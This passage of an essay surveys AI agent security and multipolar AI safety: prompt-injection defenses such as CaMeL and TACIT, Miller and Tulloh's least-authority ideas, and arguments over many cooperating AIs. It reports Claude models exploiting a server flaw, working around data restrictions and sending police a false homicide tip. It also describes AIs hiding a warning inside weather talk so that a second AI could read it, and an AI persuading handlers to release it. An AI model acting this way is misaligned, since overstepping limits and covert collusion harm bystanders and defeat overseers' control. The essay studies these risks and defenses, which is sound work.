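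CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also uses capabilities, but in another sense. One model plans the task, another reads untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the plan and tracks labels on the data. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL tracks data while the program runs, whereas TACIT checks what code can do before running it. Suppose an agent tries to email a private file to an address it found on a web page. CaMeL can use the labels on the file and the address to stop the message. In an object-capability system, code without a reference to the mail service cannot send any email. Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, with the models from CaMeL's evaluation, and found that it gave similar protection. TACIT blocked every attack but one and completed a comparable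 share of the tasks.

### An agent that nobody attacked

Agents can also do unwanted things when no one is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

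According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it used a police tip line's form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's instructions had banned actions such as buying anything, signing in to a site and typing in personal details. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

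Those instructions were a list of banned actions, much like the list that hardly helped in the CapScope tests. They also relied on the model to obey them and left it able to submit any form. A browser that could submit forms only on practice sites would have prevented the false tip. But least authority is hard to apply here, because the request left the model to find something to do on pages nobody had chosen in advance, so nobody could say which forms it needed. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

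### What least authority leaves open

An agent can misuse authority it needs. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro thought email programs were the worst case among programs people regularly use, because they need both private information and a connection to the outside world. An AI assistant that answers someone's mail needs both too, and it could send a private message to the wrong person without exceeding its authority. TACIT can prevent some of these leaks if somebody has marked the message as secret, but it can't prevent bad decisions, such as canceling the wrong flight when a customer asks to cancel one.

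People can also give an agent more authority than it should have. Even though an object capability can't be forged, a person who holds one can be persuaded to share it. CapScope can ask the user to approve a permission that the original prediction left out, although Bouras and colleagues switched this off for their tests. Asking helps when the prediction was too narrow, but it also lets an agent argue for access it doesn't need, and the user may not examine the argument closely. Odersky and colleagues note that frequent confirmation requests tire people out and that users tend to ignore them.

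Finally, these guarantees assume that the underlying platform works correctly. TACIT depends on the Scala compiler and a library of capabilities, and its protection weakens when an agent starts an outside program that the compiler hasn't checked. CapScope has the same problem with permitted commands, since running a project's tests also runs whatever code the project contains. Both teams recommend adding a sandbox, but the sandbox must also be free of flaws. An agent that can find and exploit flaws, as Claude did on an outside server, is a more serious threat to such a platform than a corrupted copy of Solitaire. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro advised keeping the core of a system small and clean, which makes flaws less likely but doesn't limit the damage a flaw can do.

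## Whether many cooperating AIs would be safer than one

Least authority limits what one agent can do, but it doesn't settle whether people would be safe in a multipolar scenario, a future in which many powerful AI systems work for different owners and no system or owner dominates. Miller and several colleagues think such a future could be safer than one in which a single AI dominates, so long as the agents have to deal with each other by consent.

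Tulloh does not appear to have publicly discussed AI safety. The argument comes mainly from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology. Miller spoke at its workshops on AI and security in 2022 and 2023, and Dean Tribble of Agoric spoke in 2024. Tulloh is not listed as a participant in any of the three. The fullest version of the argument is in a book that Miller wrote with Allison Duettmann, the institute's president, and Christine Peterson, who co-founded it. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024) gives an overview of the updated text.

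### From civilization to AI

According to Duettmann and King's summary in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, Miller argued in 2022 that people use institutions to solve problems none of them could solve alone, and that civilization is already a superintelligent system. He and Drexler had described human society similarly in *Markets and Computation*. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2018) adds that civilization has no single goal but does have a direction. People usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a society that runs on voluntary deals tends to make its members better off by their own standards.

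This tendency is weaker than it sounds, because a deal can harm people outside it. Peter McCluskey gives an example in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Computers give off heat, so a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth to the point of restricting biological life, even if all their deals were voluntary.

Much work on AI safety is about how to give a powerful AI the right goals. Miller prefers James Madison's approach to the US Constitution, according to Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023), in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*. Madison assumed that officials would sometimes want the wrong things, so the Constitution gave each of them limited powers and set institutions against one another. An ambitious president would be checked by an equally ambitious Congress. This made government slower, which Foresight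 Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, treats as a worthwhile tradeoff. Peterson and colleagues call the strategy "depessimizing" because it aims to avoid the worst outcomes instead of reaching the best one.

They consider it extraordinary that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. But those years include slavery and a civil war. Checks and balances can keep rulers from tyrannizing one another's supporters while leaving other people with no protection, and in a world of AIs the unprotected group could be humans.

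The book predicts that AIs with different goals will check each other, much as Madison expected rival interests in government to do. Drexler had suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015 that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. The reasoning is that an AI with a small share of a large economy gains more by trading with the others than by fighting them all, so it also has an interest in preserving the rules that make trade possible. According to the Foresight Institute's chapter, this stops working if one AI becomes so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, because that AI no longer needs anyone's consent.

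The prospect of a single dominant AI could also start a war. A government that believes a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, even if such an AI is impossible to build. In the talk behind Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, Miller called unchecked power in the hands of one entity a more pressing concern than the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which an AI assigned to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

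### The weak point in the plan

None of this works if an AI can break into its neighbors' computers and take what it wants. Miller said in 2022 that the infrastructure people cooperate through is extremely insecure. At the time, attacks still took human effort, which limited them, but he thought AI was already changing that.

Peterson and colleagues argue that researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. Their best example is seL4, an operating system core that has been mathematically proven to enforce its security rules. A valid proof holds however clever the attacker is, so Peterson and colleagues expect such software to resist attacks by AIs as well as by people.

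But the proof covers only the software. It assumes that the chip works as its designers intended, and a manufacturer could have added a hidden way in. Peterson and colleagues describe a processor that users could verify, but its performance would be at least ten times worse. They also note that a security measure is unlikely to catch on if it costs even 3 percent more than the insecure alternative. Another problem, raised earlier by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an AI on a secure computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues reply that people do not seem gullible enough for that. They offer no evidence and suggest that experiments might help.

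They place more hope in blockchains, where thieves attack constantly and weak systems soon fail. Tribble's 2024 talk also started from blockchains. According to the summary in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), he said smart contracts enforce the rules, which lets strangers cooperate securely, and he thought such contracts would be important for safe dealings among diverse AIs.

If AIs traded through contracts that nobody could reverse, a mistake in a contract would be permanent. The DAO was an early investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Hackers used a known bug in the contract to take about 60 million dollars, although Ethereum itself worked correctly. Ethereum's users then adopted a new version of the software in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent because it means that people can override a contract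 after the fact, but the override also rescued the victims.

### What comes from Tulloh's work

Tulloh's closest connection to the argument is a table that Peterson and colleagues credit to "Miller, Tulloh 2016". It lists six ways a principal, who makes a request, can align the decisions of the agent, who carries it out, with the principal's interests. The agent may be a person or a program. The examples below are invented and concern an AI that books a company's travel.

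| Technique | Form it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Admission control | The company uses only AIs that have passed its tests |
| Inspect its internals | Static analysis | Engineers check its code before running it |
| Allow only some actions | Least authority | It can spend 500 dollars from one account |
| Explain the request | Abstraction design | The request gives a city, dates and a price limit |
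| Reward cooperation | Incentives | Its owner earns a fee only for valid bookings |
| Monitor the effects | Reputation feedback | Travelers report bad bookings to other customers |

Each technique can make up for a weakness in another. A spending limit doesn't stop the AI from choosing a worse hotel that pays it a commission, but a fee that depends on the traveler's rating might.

Peterson and colleagues say the approach does not depend on how intelligent the agent is and can therefore serve AI safety. That is plausible for a spending limit, which works however intelligent the AI is if the software enforcing it is sound. It is much less plausible for inspection and monitoring, because both require the principal to understand what the agent is doing. Foresight Institute's chapter partly concedes this. According to the chapter, reputation works better among humans because they are poor at faking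 their motives and feel shame when they break rules, and it would be hard to build AIs that respond in the same way.

Other parts of the argument overlap with papers Tulloh co-wrote. The 2005 paper on authority supports the case for secure computers, the 2006 essay explains how institutions let people with different purposes cooperate, and the 2013 paper shows how strangers can exchange electronic rights. The comparison with Madison, the fear of a first strike and the claim that AIs would keep each other in check come from Miller, Duettmann, Peterson and the people they cite.

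### AIs that cooperate against people

McCluskey's main objection is that AIs may cooperate better with each other than with humans. The Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and AIs may not share that limit. He compares people's position to that of cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and take them to the vet. But humans also organize to spay cats, and cats can't influence that decision because they can't take part in the discussion.

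Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects something more extreme. He thinks advanced AIs could read each other's code, agree on how to divide the future and then act as one. Bayesian Investor gives reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. An AI might lie about what code it runs, and AIs of roughly human ability may not be especially good at modeling one another. McCluskey expects the truth to lie between Yudkowsky's view and the book's, and says he can't tell which is closer.

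The book's chapter on AI now discusses collusion at some length. It describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal it, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have learned nothing, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice.

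The chapter also considers AIs that can inspect each other's code and prove how the other will behave. Such AIs could make more credible promises to each other than any human could. The authors see this as an opportunity for new institutions and as a way for AIs to cooperate better than people can.

Drexler has proposed several defenses, which McCluskey quotes on Bayesian Investor. One is to have many different AIs criticize each other's answers, since any honest critic could expose a deception. Another is to give each AI only the information its task requires and no memory of earlier tasks, so it has little chance to build an alliance. McCluskey thinks the burden is bearable but doubts that ordinary developers will accept it without widespread concern about collusion. He gives these ideas a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

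Duettmann and colleagues report that a working group at the 2023 workshop examined whether private channels and lasting identities make collusion easier, and that it suggested regularly replacing some of the AIs in a group. Members recognized that such measures could also block useful cooperation and create new tools for surveillance. Replacing AIs often would also weaken reputation, which depends on lasting identities. Secure contracts could help AIs collude too. An escrow program that lets two strangers trade safely would also let two AIs conspire safely, because it works the same way whatever the trade is for.

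### Competition that becomes a race

In the 2024 workshop's summary, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that multipolar scenarios could bring more varied defenses and faster innovation, but also an arms race or a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts back on safety to keep up with the others. Different countries would also probably write different rules, which would increase the need for international coordination.

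Foresight Institute's chapter replies by distinguishing competition to build better AI from the use of AI for violence. If nobody can use AI to attack, falling behind means losing customers, and everyone benefits from better services. The danger therefore comes from physical and digital vulnerability, which the authors want to reduce first.

That answers the worry about an arms race only if the defenses arrive in time, and it doesn't address the race to the bottom. A company that skips safety tests to release a product sooner can harm people without attacking anyone. The chapter offers a partial remedy, "regulatory markets", a term from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In its version, developers and others with a stake agree on standards, and evaluators check each AI against them. Encryption could let evaluators see the results without seeing how the AI works, so no company would have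 to reveal its secrets. The chapter acknowledges that doing this on a large scale would currently be far too expensive. Duettmann also accepts that a winner-takes-all race remains possible.

At the 2024 workshop, a group that included Thiergart proposed a more centralized approach. Countries could regulate low-risk AI themselves, an international body would monitor medium-risk systems, and the riskiest would run only at a shared international facility modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would slow a race by taking the most dangerous systems out of the competition. It would also put a great deal of power in one place, which Miller wants to avoid.

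### People with little to sell

A market serves people who have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that human skills would have little or no economic value once AI outperformed people at everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power.

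One reply in the book is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it frees her to spend that time on surgery. But the principle guarantees only some gain, which may be too small to live on. If an AI can do a bookkeeper's daily work for 10 cents, including the rent on its chips, no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than about 10 cents a day.

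Peterson and colleagues therefore want people to own capital, which would earn high returns in a fast-growing economy. They revive Drexler's Inheritance Day proposal, under which everyone alive on a chosen date would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. A trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually, so that people could not lose everything through early mistakes. Nobody would have to give up existing property, which should reduce political opposition.

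This is a better answer than comparative advantage because it doesn't depend on people's work being worth anything. But Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share would be. Owners also need someone to enforce their claims. If AIs did all the mining, policing and judging, a person's title to an asteroid would have value only to the extent that those AIs respected it. Unlike Madison's officials, who depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and votes, the AIs might not depend on people for anything.

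### One attacker may be enough

Checks and balances are meant to stop someone from taking power. They are less useful against someone who only wants to destroy, because a coalition that forms after the attack is too late. Peterson and colleagues take this problem seriously for engineered diseases. A small laboratory is much harder to detect than a nuclear program, and they judge that preventing an attack would take about as much monitoring as there is in a pervasive surveillance state. They add that governments have failed to stop even the drug trade, which is far larger and more visible.

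Their solution is a decentralized network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to humans only when it met criteria set in advance. They cite ThinThread, a program that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals and was meant to unlock it only if a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled ThinThread shortly before the September 11, 2001, attacks and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

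The example shows that someone can design such a system, but also that an agency may prefer one without the safeguards. Such monitoring also needs common rules about what to look for and some power to act on a warning. The argument for many AIs therefore relies on an institution that covers everyone, though its supporters want many parties to oversee that institution.

### Markets with a supervisor

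Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of less capable agents working together, so testing each agent separately would not be enough. They propose that agents trade inside sandbox economies, which are markets wholly or partly sealed off from the ordinary economy. Market rules, backed by audits, reputation systems and human oversight, would govern the trades.

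This has much in common with an agoric system, and several of the safeguards match techniques in Miller and Tulloh's table. The main difference is that somebody runs the market and decides what may pass in or out. That would help with collusion and harm to outsiders, which voluntary trade alone does not prevent. But it raises Madison's other problem of how to make the government control itself.

Researchers are already using markets to try to make groups of AI agents better at work such as mathematics, finance and hardware design. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, much as programs bid for processor time in the 1988 auctions. The agents earn or lose money according to what they contribute, and gradually take on specialized roles. If this approach succeeds, markets will make groups of AIs more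 powerful whether or not anyone has worked out how to keep them in check.
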